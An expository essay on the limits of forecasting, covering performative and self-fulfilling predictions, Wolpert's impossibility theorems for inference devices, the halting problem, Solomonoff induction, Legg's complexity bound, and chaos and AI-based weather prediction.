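In a 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and a paper by Herbert Simon on election polls answered this argument by showing that a forecaster can often allow for the public's reaction in advance.

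Suppose that a candidate's vote share depends on the published forecast *f* like this:

vote share = 0.40 + 0.3*f*.

The candidate gains three points for every ten points in the forecast, perhaps because some voters like to back a winner. If a pollster publishes 50%, the candidate gets 55%. If the pollster publishes 60%, the candidate gets 58%. The correct forecast is somewhere between the two, where the forecast and the result are equal:

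*f* = 0.40 + 0.3*f*, so 0.7*f* = 0.40 and *f* ≈ 0.571.

Publishing 57.1% produces a vote share of 57.1%. This is a self-consistent forecast, one that comes true after people have reacted to it.

The general proof uses the same idea. On a graph with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting vote share up the side, both from 0% to 100%, a diagonal line marks the points where the two are equal. The curve of results can't start below the diagonal at a forecast of 0% or end above it at 100%, so if it has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. The 1954 papers used a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, which extends this to several quantities at once. It requires the quantities to stay within limits and the reaction to be continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the result.

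Scriven objected that elections may well have such a jump, because at 50% the forecast switches from one winner to the other. A candidate might get 53% of the vote if the forecast is 50% or lower, but only 47% if it is higher, because some supporters then vote the other way. Every forecast up to 50% is then too low and every forecast above 50% is too high, so no published figure can be right. The objection is sound, but a jump this clean requires many voters to change their minds at exactly the same figure. If some change at 48%, others at 51% and others at 55%, the curve becomes nearly smooth, and there is again a forecast that is very nearly correct.

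A bigger practical problem is that the forecaster has to know the curve. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this includes knowing how much people will believe the forecast, and that each level of belief has its own correct forecast. If voters react half as strongly as the pollster thinks, the candidate gains 1.5 points instead of three for every ten points in the forecast. The self-consistent forecast is then about 47.1%. If the pollster publishes 57.1%, the candidate gets 48.6% and loses.

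A correct public forecast may also not exist. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that unless the forecast used only a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct one might not exist, even when the economy was otherwise well behaved. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that most self-defeating public forecasts have at least one correct version. Grunberg and Modigliani's 1954 results show that publishing a forecast does not always make it wrong, but they do not guarantee that a correct forecast exists in a particular case.

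People who learn from their mistakes can make forecasting easier. Palacio-Vera models "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they think will be busy. These drivers change their expectations after each error, and the traffic settles at a level that doesn't depend on what anyone first announced. If there are enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people believe it.

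### The best score against the contrary box

The contrary box has no self-consistent forecast, because its reaction jumps from one colour to the other. Someone might hope to do better by giving a probability. Suppose the forecaster types in the probability of green, and the box lights red if this is 50% or more and green if it is less. The Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, then comes out like this:

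| Forecast probability of green | Light that comes on | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | red | 0.81 |
| 60% | red | 0.36 |
| 50% | red | 0.25 |
| 40% | green | 0.36 |
| 10% | green | 0.81 |

A forecaster can guarantee a score of 0.25 by saying 50% every time, and any other forecast scores worse. Someone who knows nothing about the box can get the same score. Choosing the forecast at random does not help, because the box reads the number before it reacts.

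A less extreme version of the box might light green with a probability of 100% minus the forecast chance of green. A forecast of 50% is then self-consistent, because green does have a 50% chance, but the expected Brier score is still 0.25. A public forecast can therefore be honest and correct without helping anyone predict which light will come on.

### When the forecaster selects the outcome

In some situations, more than one forecast would come true if published. Imagine a bank that can pay out 30% of its deposits at short notice. In a normal week, customers withdraw 5%. If they read a forecast that withdrawals will exceed 30%, they fear that the bank will run out of money, and they try to withdraw 90%.

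If a trusted forecaster predicts that a bank's customers will withdraw 5% of deposits this week, they withdraw 5%. If the forecaster predicts 90%, they try to withdraw 90% and the bank fails. The choice of forecast therefore determines whether the bank fails. Either forecast would be exactly right, so checking it against events afterwards gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

Ismael describes a case in which this freedom is complete. A predictor is asked, "What is the answer to the question that is about to be displayed?" Any answer it displays will be true, so it can choose an answer for that answer's effects. Ismael thinks people are in this position when they make decisions, since deciding to go for a walk is like making a forecast that fulfils itself.

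Bank customers are what Palacio-Vera calls "trackers", people who do what they expect others to do. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one is not. The main obstacle is getting customers to believe the forecaster. A blogger nobody trusts can predict a run on the bank without causing one, but a trusted AI system that most customers consult could start a run with one answer.

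### Systems that learn from their own effects

Machine learning researchers met the same problem when their models began to influence the people they were predicting. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues formalized it as performative prediction, which drops the usual assumption that a model's predictions don't affect how the world produces data. A "distribution map" specifies the data each model would lead to, just as the formula above gives a vote share for each published forecast.

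*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a loop in which developers fit a model to data and deploy it, its predictions change the data, and the developers can then fit the model again. In the election example, a pollster who publishes 50% sees a result of 55%, publishes 55% next time and sees 56.5%, then publishes 56.5% and sees 56.95%. If voters keep reacting in the same way, the forecasts settle at 57.1% without the pollster knowing the formula.

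This fails when people react too strongly. Suppose the share of drivers who take a certain bridge is 1.1 − 1.2*f*, where *f* is the share that a traffic app forecasts. A forecast of 50% would come true. But if the app starts at 55% and always publishes the latest result, its next forecasts are 44%, 57%, 41% and 60%, each further from 50% than the last. If the app instead moves only a tenth of the way towards the latest result each day, its forecast goes from 55% to 53.9%, then 53.0%, and approaches 50%.

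*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that all "no-regret" algorithms, which keep updating as data come in, converge to performative stability. An algorithm is no-regret if its average error in the long run is no worse than that of the best single model chosen with hindsight. At a performatively stable point, no other model would do better *on the data that the current model produces*. Many common learning methods are no-regret, so they can reach a stable point without anyone designing them to allow for their influence on the data.

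Perdomo's 2025 paper drops the requirement that people react smoothly. It proves that an algorithm can find calibrated forecasts however predictions affect outcomes, as long as the outcomes stay within limits. Calibrated means, for example, that events with a forecast of 70% happen about 70% of the time. The result doesn't contradict the contrary box, because the forecaster can vary its forecasts at random and calibration is measured over many trials.

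A forecaster facing the box could toss a coin each time and give green a probability of either 49.9% or 50.1%. The box lights green after the lower number and red after the higher one. Rounded to the nearest percent, every forecast is 50%, and green comes on about half the time, so the forecasts look perfectly calibrated. But each one was on the wrong side of 50%, and the Brier score is about 0.251. Perdomo makes the general point that forecasts can pass a very wide range of calibration tests and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

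The guarantee also requires repetition. The possible error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many trials. An app that predicts millions of journeys can gather that many, but a government deciding whether to join a currency union makes that decision only once.

A forecast can also be calibrated even when a better one is available. Suppose a bank's customers react to a published *probability* of a run, and a forecast of 50% makes a run 50% likely. That forecast is calibrated, with a squared error of 0.25. If a forecast of 0% prevents the run and a forecast of 100% ensures it, both have an error of 0. A forecaster can therefore improve its accuracy by making events more predictable, which Perdomo calls steering. Training a system only for accuracy would reward it equally for saving the bank and for ruining it. Its developers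 can instead train it for the outcome they want as well as for accuracy, but then they are asking for more than a forecast.

A system is also harder to test when it influences what it predicts. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines what a model's effect on its existing users reveals about people who have not used it yet. In the worst case, the existing users make the predictions come true and the wider population makes them false. An app might predict that its users will save more money, and its keen early users might do so partly because it told them they would. Its developers would then overestimate how well it predicts everyone else. Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on this error and find a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning about it from the results. They also find that retraining on data the model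 has already influenced can tighten these limits.

Medicine shows why avoiding influence is often the wrong goal. As *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) observes, doctors predict illness partly to prevent it. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% chance of a heart attack without treatment. Doctors treat them all, and only 10 have heart attacks. The model's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.18, while a model that had said 10% would have scored 0.09. Yet the doctors acted because of the 40% forecast, and might have done nothing if the forecast had been 10%.

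Conditional forecasts deal with most of this problem. A model can correctly predict a 40% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with it, whatever the doctors do. But if they treat everyone, they can check only the 10%. To check the 40%, they would need to leave some patients untreated or find similar patients who weren't treated.

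## Proofs that no device can predict everything

A counterpredictive device makes a forecast false by reacting to it. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert (2017) proves that every predictor inside the universe gets some question wrong, even if nothing reacts to its answers. His proof relies only on a definition of what it means to answer questions about the universe from inside it. Other mathematicians have proved related limits for machines that learn patterns from data.

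### What an inference device is

In Wolpert's account, observing, predicting, remembering and controlling are the four ways to get information about the world, and all four have the same structure. For example, an astronomer might program a computer at 9 a.m. with the question "Will the sky over Greenwich be cloudy at noon?" and read its answer at 11. The astronomer and the computer are both part of the universe, so a complete history of the universe includes how they set up the calculation and what answer they got.

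Write *u* for one possible history of the universe, covering all of space and time. An inference device is a pair of functions:

- The setup function *X*(*u*) gives the device's setup in that history, including its program, its data and the question.
- The conclusion function *Y*(*u*) gives its final answer, which is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no".

The definition leaves out how the device works, so it covers a person with a notebook as well as a supercomputer or a language model.

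Let Γ (gamma) be some quantity, such as the state of the sky at noon. The device *infers* Γ if, for every value Γ could have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does Γ have this value?" A setup guarantees a correct answer if the answer is correct in every possible history with that setup.

Wolpert illustrates this with a universe that has only three possible histories:

| History | Setup *X* | Answer *Y* | Quantity Γ |
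|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | 1 |
| b | 2 | no | 1 |
| c | 1 | no | 2 |

Γ can be 1 or 2, so the device has to answer both "Is Γ equal to 1?" and "Is Γ equal to 2?" Setup 1 occurs in histories a and c. The device answers "yes" in a, where Γ is 1, and "no" in c, where Γ is 2, so setup 1 always answers the first question correctly. Setup 2 occurs only in history b, where Γ is 1 and the device answers "no", which is correct for the second question. The device therefore infers Γ. If its answer in c were "yes", neither setup would reliably answer the first question, and the device would not infer Γ.

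This is a very easy test to pass. With setup 2 the device can always answer "no", because that setup never occurs when Γ is 2. Wolpert acknowledges that a device gets credit even for being right by accident. This strengthens the impossibility results, since a device that fails an easy test would also fail a harder one, but it weakens the positive results. For example, Wolpert proves that if the possible histories can be numbered one by one, then for any quantity with at least three possible values there is a device that infers it. The device in this proof has a different setup for every history and answers "yes" in just one history, so the proof doesn't show how to build a useful forecaster.

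### A question that every device gets wrong

The first theorem is that for every device there is a quantity it does not infer. To prove it, let the quantity be the device's own answer, so that Γ = *Y*. One question about this quantity is "Is your answer to this question 'no'?" The correct reply is always the opposite of the device's answer, which is −*Y*. A correct device would therefore need *Y* = −*Y*, which is impossible because *Y* is either 1 or −1.

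Wolpert also gives a version that is about the physical state of the world. Suppose that the universe follows classical laws, under which two different states never turn into the same state. Let *S* be the set of all states the universe could be in at noon if Laplace was thinking "yes" at eleven. At nine, someone asks Laplace, "Will the universe be outside *S* at noon?", and by eleven he has settled on an answer.

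If Laplace is thinking "yes" at eleven, the universe will be inside *S* at noon, and if he is thinking "no", it will be outside *S*, so he is wrong either way. Someone could describe *S* using only the positions and speeds of particles at noon, without mentioning Laplace.

The proof doesn't require anyone to hear Laplace's answer or react to it. He would fail even if a friend gave him a truthful note saying that the universe will be outside *S*, because the note can be truthful only if he goes on to think "no". The proof doesn't depend on the order of events either. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) applies it to observation and memory, and concludes that no instrument or recording device can be infallible on every question.

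Another device may be able to answer the question that Laplace cannot, but combining devices does not remove the limit. Laplace could assemble a team of demons, each of which answers questions the others cannot, with an overseer that passes every question to the right demon. The team also receives a question and gives a final answer, so it is an inference device too. It cannot correctly answer the question "Will the team's final answer be 'no'?" Adding another demon creates a larger team, with a new question that it gets wrong. Popper similarly extended his proof from single predictors to societies of them.

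Wolpert calls the proofs "almost trivial", and they matter because they assume so little. Popper's self-simulating computer fails because it runs out of time, but here Laplace fails however fast he calculates. The theorem doesn't depend on chaos, quantum randomness or a limit on the speed of signals. It holds even in a universe with a finite number of states, and even for imaginary machines that can solve problems no ordinary computer can. It does not apply to a predictor outside the universe, because its answers are not part of any history of the universe.

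### Alice and Bob

The second theorem concerns two devices that try to predict each other. It applies only if they are *distinguishable*, meaning that every setup of one can occur with every setup of the other. If Alice and Bob are distinguishable, asking Alice a question never prevents anyone from asking Bob any question. Wolpert suggests thinking of a device as having free will if the other devices' setups don't restrict its own.

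The theorem is that two distinguishable devices cannot both infer each other's answers. Suppose that Alice and Bob could:

1. Bob would have a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is Alice's answer 'yes'?" With this setup, his answer always matches hers.
2. Alice would have a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is Bob's answer 'no'?" With this setup, her answer is always the opposite of his.
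3. Because they are distinguishable, these two setups occur together in some possible history. In that history their answers would have to be both the same and different, which is impossible.

Bob may still be an infallible predictor of Alice, as long as she isn't an infallible predictor of him. In any group of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the others. The limit also applies to control, because under Wolpert's definition, a device that controls something also infers it.

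The theorem fails without distinguishability. Suppose a switch always sends Alice and Bob the same question. If the question is "Is the other person's answer 'yes'?", they can both say "yes" or both say "no", and both will be right. If it is "Is the other person's answer 'no'?", one can say "yes" and the other "no", and both will be right. They can predict each other perfectly because the switch never sends them different questions. Two copies of an AI system might be in this position if one company chose all their inputs, but systems belonging to rival companies probably would not be.

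### When answers need only be probably right

Both theorems are about guarantees, which a single possible error would break. Wolpert therefore also considers the case where some histories are more likely than others. He defines a device's accuracy on a question as its chance of being right minus its chance of being wrong, using the best setup for that question. Its overall accuracy is the average over all questions about the quantity. An infallible device scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.

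By this measure, the second theorem becomes what Wolpert calls "barely true". Two distinguishable devices can predict each other with accuracies as close to 1 as anyone likes, provided that the awkward combinations of questions are rare. The following numbers fit Wolpert's example:

| Alice's question about Bob's answer | Bob's question about Alice's answer | Probability | Their answers | Who is right |
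|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it "yes"? | Is it "yes"? | 94% | the same | both |
| Is it "yes"? | Is it "no"? | 2% | different | Bob |
| Is it "no"? | Is it "yes"? | 2% | different | Alice |
| Is it "no"? | Is it "no"? | 2% | different | both |

Alice and Bob are each right 98% of the time, and their accuracies are also about 0.98. All four combinations are possible, so Alice and Bob are distinguishable.

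The limit is much stricter if separate coin tosses choose the two questions, so that each combination has a probability of 25%. Wolpert proves that the product of the two accuracies then cannot exceed 1/4. If Alice and Bob keep to the pattern in the table, each is always right about "Is it 'no'?" and right half the time about "Is it 'yes'?" Each therefore answers correctly 75% of the time but has an accuracy of 1/2 on this measure, which makes the product exactly 1/4.

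Wolpert's devices must answer "yes" or "no" even in this version. Two players may be able to predict each other better if they can give probabilities. In the game of matching pennies, Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. Alice wins if the coins match and Bob wins if they don't. Neither can be sure of the other's choice, but if both choose at random, both can correctly forecast a 50% chance of heads.

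It is harder to explain how players could *learn* to make such forecasts. Alice's beliefs must give some probability to the strategy Bob is using, but his strategy depends on his beliefs about hers, and so on. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) discusses several proofs that such learning is impossible under certain conditions. In one, Dean Foster and Peyton Young change the players' rewards by tiny random amounts. A rational player chooses at random only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same, which almost never happens after such a change. The players then stop randomizing and fail to learn to predict each other.

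Wyeth and colleagues get around these results with a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it, and sometimes answers at random. If a program consults the oracle on whether it will choose heads, then does the opposite of the answer, the oracle can answer "yes" half the time. The program then chooses heads half the time, and a forecast of 50% is correct. With such an oracle, players who update their beliefs by the rules of probability eventually play almost as well as they could if they knew each other's strategies. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that also predict their own actions.

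These results show that predictors can assign probabilities to each other's behavior without contradiction, but no real machine has a reflective oracle. A computer can only approximate one, and it can never compute how close its approximation is.

### The halting problem

Most of the limits on learning machines go back to Turing's 1936 proof that no program can always tell whether a given program will eventually halt.

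Suppose an engineer had a checker that was always right about whether a program halts on a given input. The engineer could write a new program that reads the text of any program and uses the checker to test whether that program halts when it reads its own text. If the checker outputs "yes", the new program runs forever, and if the checker outputs "no", the new program halts. When the new program reads its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker is wrong.

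Wolpert regards the first theorem about inference devices as the counterpart of this result. Ord points out in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* that the contradiction arises only when a type of machine is used to answer the question about its own type. A hypothetical machine more powerful than any ordinary computer could determine which ordinary programs halt, but not which machines like itself do in every case.

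The halting problem is also less of an obstacle when there is a deadline. Running a program for a billion steps will always show whether it halts within that limit, though this may be slow.

### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

Imagine a machine that sees a sequence of 1s and 0s, perhaps standing for rainy and dry days, and has to guess the next digit. A simple predictor might guess whichever digit has been more common so far, and guess 0 if there is a tie. Someone with a copy of this predictor can defeat it by running it at each step and writing down the opposite of its guess:

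| Digits so far | Predictor's guess | Next digit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence continues 101010…, a simple pattern, but the predictor gets every digit wrong. A programmer could add a rule that recognises alternating digits, and the improved predictor would learn this sequence. But reversing its guesses would produce another sequence that it gets entirely wrong. This method works on any predictor that a computer can run. The resulting sequence is always computable, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and reversing each guess.

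Giving probabilities doesn't help here either, just as it didn't against the contrary box. The opponent can always choose a digit that the predictor gave a probability of 50% or less, so the predictor's Brier score is never better than the 0.25 it would get by assigning 50% every time.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to develop a formal logic of learning from evidence. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that Putnam's original proof was more complicated but showed that the same two demands conflict. A universal learning method should eventually detect every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable. The opposite sequence shows that no method can meet both demands.

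Philosophers are still working out how much of Carnap's project can survive. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) study ways of assigning probabilities to statements in a language that includes arithmetic. In several natural systems, the probabilities are so far from computable that arithmetic cannot define them. In the most natural weaker system they find, arithmetic can define the probabilities, but a computer still can't calculate them.

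### An ideal predictor that no computer can run

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, proposed in 1964 a predictor that learns every computable pattern. It considers all computable hypotheses at once and gives more weight to those that predict well.

A version with three hypotheses shows how this works. Suppose the predictor starts with a weight of 1/4 on "every digit is 1", 1/4 on "the digits alternate, starting with 1" and 1/2 on "each digit is a fair coin toss". It then sees 1010. The first hypothesis is now impossible. The alternating hypothesis gave these digits a probability of 1, and the coin hypothesis gave them 1/16. Multiplying by the starting weights gives 1/4 and 1/32, so the alternating hypothesis now has 8/9 of the total weight. The predictor's probability that the next digit is 1 is

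8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18, or about 94%.

Solomonoff's predictor does this with infinitely many hypotheses. If a hypothesis starts with weight *w*, the predictor always gives the observed digits at least *w* times the probability that the hypothesis gives them. Logarithmic scoring penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under this scoring, if *w* is 1/1,024, the predictor's total penalty is never more than 10 bits above that of the hypothesis, even after a billion digits. The extra penalty per digit therefore shrinks towards zero.

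The opposite sequence doesn't contradict this guarantee, because no program can generate it. If a program could run Solomonoff's predictor, it could also generate the opposite sequence. That sequence would then be one of the computable hypotheses, so the predictor would have to learn it while getting every digit wrong, which is impossible. The predictor is therefore uncomputable.

The halting problem prevents a computer from weighing all the hypotheses, because it would have to determine which programs keep producing digits forever. A program that has produced nothing for a year might produce its next digit tomorrow or never. A later version by Solomonoff and Leonid Levin includes programs that stall, but its predictions remain uncomputable. According to Sterkenburg, a computer can produce a series of estimates that approach the right prediction, but it can't determine how close each one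 is, and a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one. Someone who needs a forecast has to stop the computation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and therefore has an opposite sequence.

Some researchers nevertheless treat Solomonoff's predictor as an ideal that machine learning is approaching. Sterkenburg objects that *any* computable predictor counts as an approximation of it under a suitable choice of details, and that every approximation loses the universality that made the ideal attractive. The objection seems right. Every real learning system has built-in assumptions that suit some kinds of data and not others, so asking which kinds they suit is more useful than asking how close the system is to an ideal. Even the ideal assumes that the patterns it predicts are ones a computer could generate, and nobody knows whether nature always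 follows such patterns.

### How complex a strong predictor has to be

No computable predictor can learn everything, and Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no short and elegant one can learn even nearly everything. The proof holds even for predictors with unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor is considered to have learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Its complexity is the length of the shortest program that implements it, known as Kolmogorov complexity.

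A very simple predictor can learn *some* very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always says 0 can learn a sequence of a million random digits followed by endless zeros. But a predictor that learns *every* sequence up to complexity *n* must itself have a complexity of at least about *n*:

1. Take a predictor whose shortest program is *k* bits long.
2. A program for its opposite sequence needs those *k* bits and a few more, say *c*, for the instruction to reverse each guess.
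3. The predictor never learns this sequence, because it gets every digit wrong.
4. If the predictor learns every sequence up to complexity *n*, this one must be more complex than that. So *k* + *c* is greater than *n*.

If *c* is 100, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must have a program longer than 999,900 bits. Legg also proves that such a predictor can have a program not much longer than this minimum.

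The theorem rules out a short universal formula for forecasting, but it hardly restricts large AI systems. A language model with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up 16 trillion bits. The theorem would allow a program of that size to learn every pattern of almost the same complexity, although size alone doesn't ensure that it will.

Legg also shows that the sequences that require a complex predictor take an extremely long time to generate. One short predictor can learn every sequence that some program generates in at most 2^*n* steps for the first *n* digits. For 50 digits, that limit is more than a quadrillion steps. The predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits to see which ones match the data. To predict the 51st digit, it needs about 5 × 10³⁰ steps, which would take about 160,000 years on a computer that does a billion billion steps a second. For patterns that can be generated quickly,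 the obstacle is therefore a practical limit on computing time, and better methods might reduce it.

Legg also proved a result using Gödel's work on unprovable statements. Beyond a complexity of roughly 1,000 bits, nobody can prove within a given system of mathematics that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that complexity, even if it does. Developers of very general predictors therefore have to rely largely on experiments to find out how well their predictors work. They may still be able to prove more limited claims, such as that a predictor learns every repeating pattern.

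### What the proofs leave predictable

The theorems show that every device gets some question wrong, but they don't show that all devices get the same question wrong. For example, Laplace cannot say whether the universe will be outside *S* at noon, but his neighbour may be able to.

Each proof builds the unanswerable question out of the predictor itself. To show that an election was such a question for some forecaster, someone would have to show that the result depended on the forecaster's answer in a suitable way, for example that in every possible history the result was the opposite of what the forecaster said. Nothing about elections in general implies this. Wolpert acknowledges that the limits are often irrelevant, because people usually want answers to particular questions, not to all possible ones.

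Markets may come closer, because traders act on forecasts. If most traders use the same model and it predicts that a share price will rise on Friday, they may buy on Thursday and cause the rise a day early. The price could then resemble the model's opposite sequence. But this is a claim about how traders behave, so it needs evidence from economics. A model that only one small pension fund uses would probably have no such effect.

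An enemy with a copy of a general's forecasting software and enough computing power to run it could do the opposite of what the software predicts. The proofs show that such an enemy is possible, but not that any real army has this ability.

The proofs also don't establish how often a device must fail. A weather computer could correctly predict every storm, drought and frost for a century without contradicting any of these theorems, as long as it got a question about its own answers wrong.

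## Chaos and the limits set by small errors

Computer weather forecasts go wrong within a couple of weeks because they start from slightly inaccurate measurements, and the atmosphere magnifies the inaccuracies. The failure does not come from asking the computers about their own answers.

A system is chaotic if small errors in its starting state grow exponentially. This can happen even in a deterministic system. An embedded predictor has to measure the starting state with instruments of finite precision, so its forecast starts with some error.

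### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Mathematicians call the growth rate of small errors the Lyapunov exponent and write it as λ (lambda). An error that starts at size *e* grows to about *e* × exp(λ*t*) after time *t*. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest size its user can tolerate, so

time ≈ (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error / initial error).

If the tolerated error is as large as the error of someone who always forecasts the long-run average, this time is the prediction horizon.

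Suppose that errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, that the measurements are off by 1°C, and that the user can tolerate an error of 8°C. Going from 1 to 8 takes three doublings, so the forecast lasts six days. Measurements twice as accurate would add one doubling, or two days. A forecast that lasted thirty days would need measurements 4,096 times as accurate. Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that reducing the initial error brings only logarithmic returns. A faster computer wouldn't help in this example, because it would only produce the same inaccurate forecast sooner.

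### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, calculates the prediction horizon for a simplified pinball machine. Three disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board. Each has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between any two is 5 cm. The ball bounces among them without losing speed, and the player wants to keep it there as long as possible.

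1. Suppose the ball is heading for a point slightly to one side of a disk's centre. If its path misses the centre by a distance *b*, it hits the surface at an angle θ, where *b* = *R* sin θ.
2. A small error d*b* in the path changes this angle by dθ = d*b* / (*R* cos θ).
3. The bounce turns the ball through 2θ, so the error in its new direction is 2dθ.
4. The ball then travels at least a distance *L* to the next disk. By the time it arrives, its position is off by at least 2*L* dθ, which is at least (2*L*/*R*) d*b*, or 5d*b*.

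Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by about five. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows to 2.4 cm in twelve bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the next disk in the middle might miss it.

The horizon formula gives these results for other starting errors:

| Error in the starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
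|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometres (about one atom) | 11.9 |

A fivefold improvement in aim adds one bounce, and a thousandfold improvement adds about four. Anyone who knew exactly where the path started could trace it with a ruler and compass, so the calculation isn't the difficult part.

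Heninger argues that nobody could place the ball more precisely than an atom's width, even in principle. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing an object's position more precisely makes its speed less certain, and an error in speed soon becomes an error in position. Heninger is right that a limit exists, but puts it too early for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball that takes a twentieth of a second to cross the gap, the uncertainty principle would allow the starting position to be set about ten million times more precisely than an atom's width. This extra precision adds only ten bounces, making the limit about 22 instead of 12.

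Heat is the more immediate obstacle. Atoms in steel at room temperature vibrate by roughly a tenth of their own width, so the edges of the ball and the disks are not perfectly steady. Cooling the machine would reduce this vibration, but it cannot remove quantum uncertainty. On the usual view of quantum physics, there is therefore a limit in principle to how far ahead the ball's path can be predicted. A full quantum calculation would not get around this limit. According to Heninger, the calculated wave that represents the ball spreads as fast as the ordinary error does, and soon gives the ball some chance of being almost anywhere on the board.

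### Where the two-week limit for weather comes from

In the pinball machine, each fivefold improvement in precision makes one more bounce predictable, until quantum effects set a limit. Greater precision may not keep extending forecasts of the atmosphere. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1969) proposed that some fluids that follow deterministic laws are "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems". Any initial error, however small, would make forecasts of such fluids fail after a fixed time.

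The reason is that air moves on many scales at once, from gusts to continent-sized weather systems, and errors double faster on smaller scales. Suppose an error takes six days to spread from weather systems 1,000 km wide to the whole planet, three days to spread from 500 km to 1,000 km, a day and a half from 250 km to 500 km, and so on. The total is 6 + 3 + 1.5 + …, which never exceeds twelve days, even if the error starts in an eddy the size of a coin. In the horizon formula, λ rises as the error shrinks, so better measurements extend the forecast by less and less. Meteorologists often reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this stronger claim.

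The two-week limit on weather prediction came from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, though people often credit it to Lorenz. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (2024) traces the figure to a computer model of the atmosphere in which errors doubled every five days. At that rate an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks. Charney's group put the limit at about two weeks in winter and somewhat longer in summer. In 1969 Lorenz estimated "perhaps three weeks", but he was reluctant to name a maximum because his assumptions were hard to defend.

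In *Climatic Predictability* (1975), Lorenz estimated that errors in the smallest motions reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After a day or so, they cause errors of about one degree in the larger weather patterns. These errors then double every three days, reaching about eight degrees after nine more days. He concluded that there was an "absolute limit of a few weeks" for forecasting day-to-day weather.

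*Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* compares the two-week figure to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Both are extrapolations from experience rather than laws of physics. The comparison seems fair, but there is better evidence that some limit exists, because detailed physics-based models also show small errors growing faster than large ones.

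### What AI weather models have shown

Since about 2022, neural networks have matched or beaten the best physics-based weather forecasts on many standard measures. Their developers train them on about forty years of reconstructed past weather, usually to predict the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead. To forecast further ahead, the network takes its own output as the next input. Once trained, it runs thousands of times faster than a physics-based model.

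Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used Google DeepMind's model GraphCast to challenge the two-week limit. They took 732 starting times in 2020 and repeatedly adjusted each starting state to make the forecast better match the weather that followed. The error ten days ahead fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. They also adjusted a smaller set of 61 starting states to fit 32 days of weather, and the resulting forecasts were about as accurate 15 days ahead as ordinary ones were 5 days ahead.

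Meteorologists commonly call a forecast useful as long as its pattern of departures from normal correlates with the real pattern at 0.6 or higher. By this standard, the adjusted forecasts of air pressure patterns were useful for 27.5 days. Vonich and Hakim conclude that some starting states would produce forecasts that stay accurate far beyond two weeks. Their method requires data on the weather being predicted, so they don't claim that anyone could find such a state in time to use it.

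It is harder to establish whether the atmosphere itself is that predictable. In a chaotic model, slightly different starting states lead to many different futures, so a search guided by the known outcome may find a starting state that produces it for the wrong reasons. When Vonich and Hakim put their adjusted states into another AI model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, the four-day forecast error fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Much of the improvement in GraphCast therefore seems to come from compensating for its faults.

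On average, the adjustments strengthened the circulation of air in the tropics, which other evidence suggests the reconstructed weather data understate. But applying this average adjustment alone reduced errors by only 1–2%, so nearly all the gain came from changes specific to each date.

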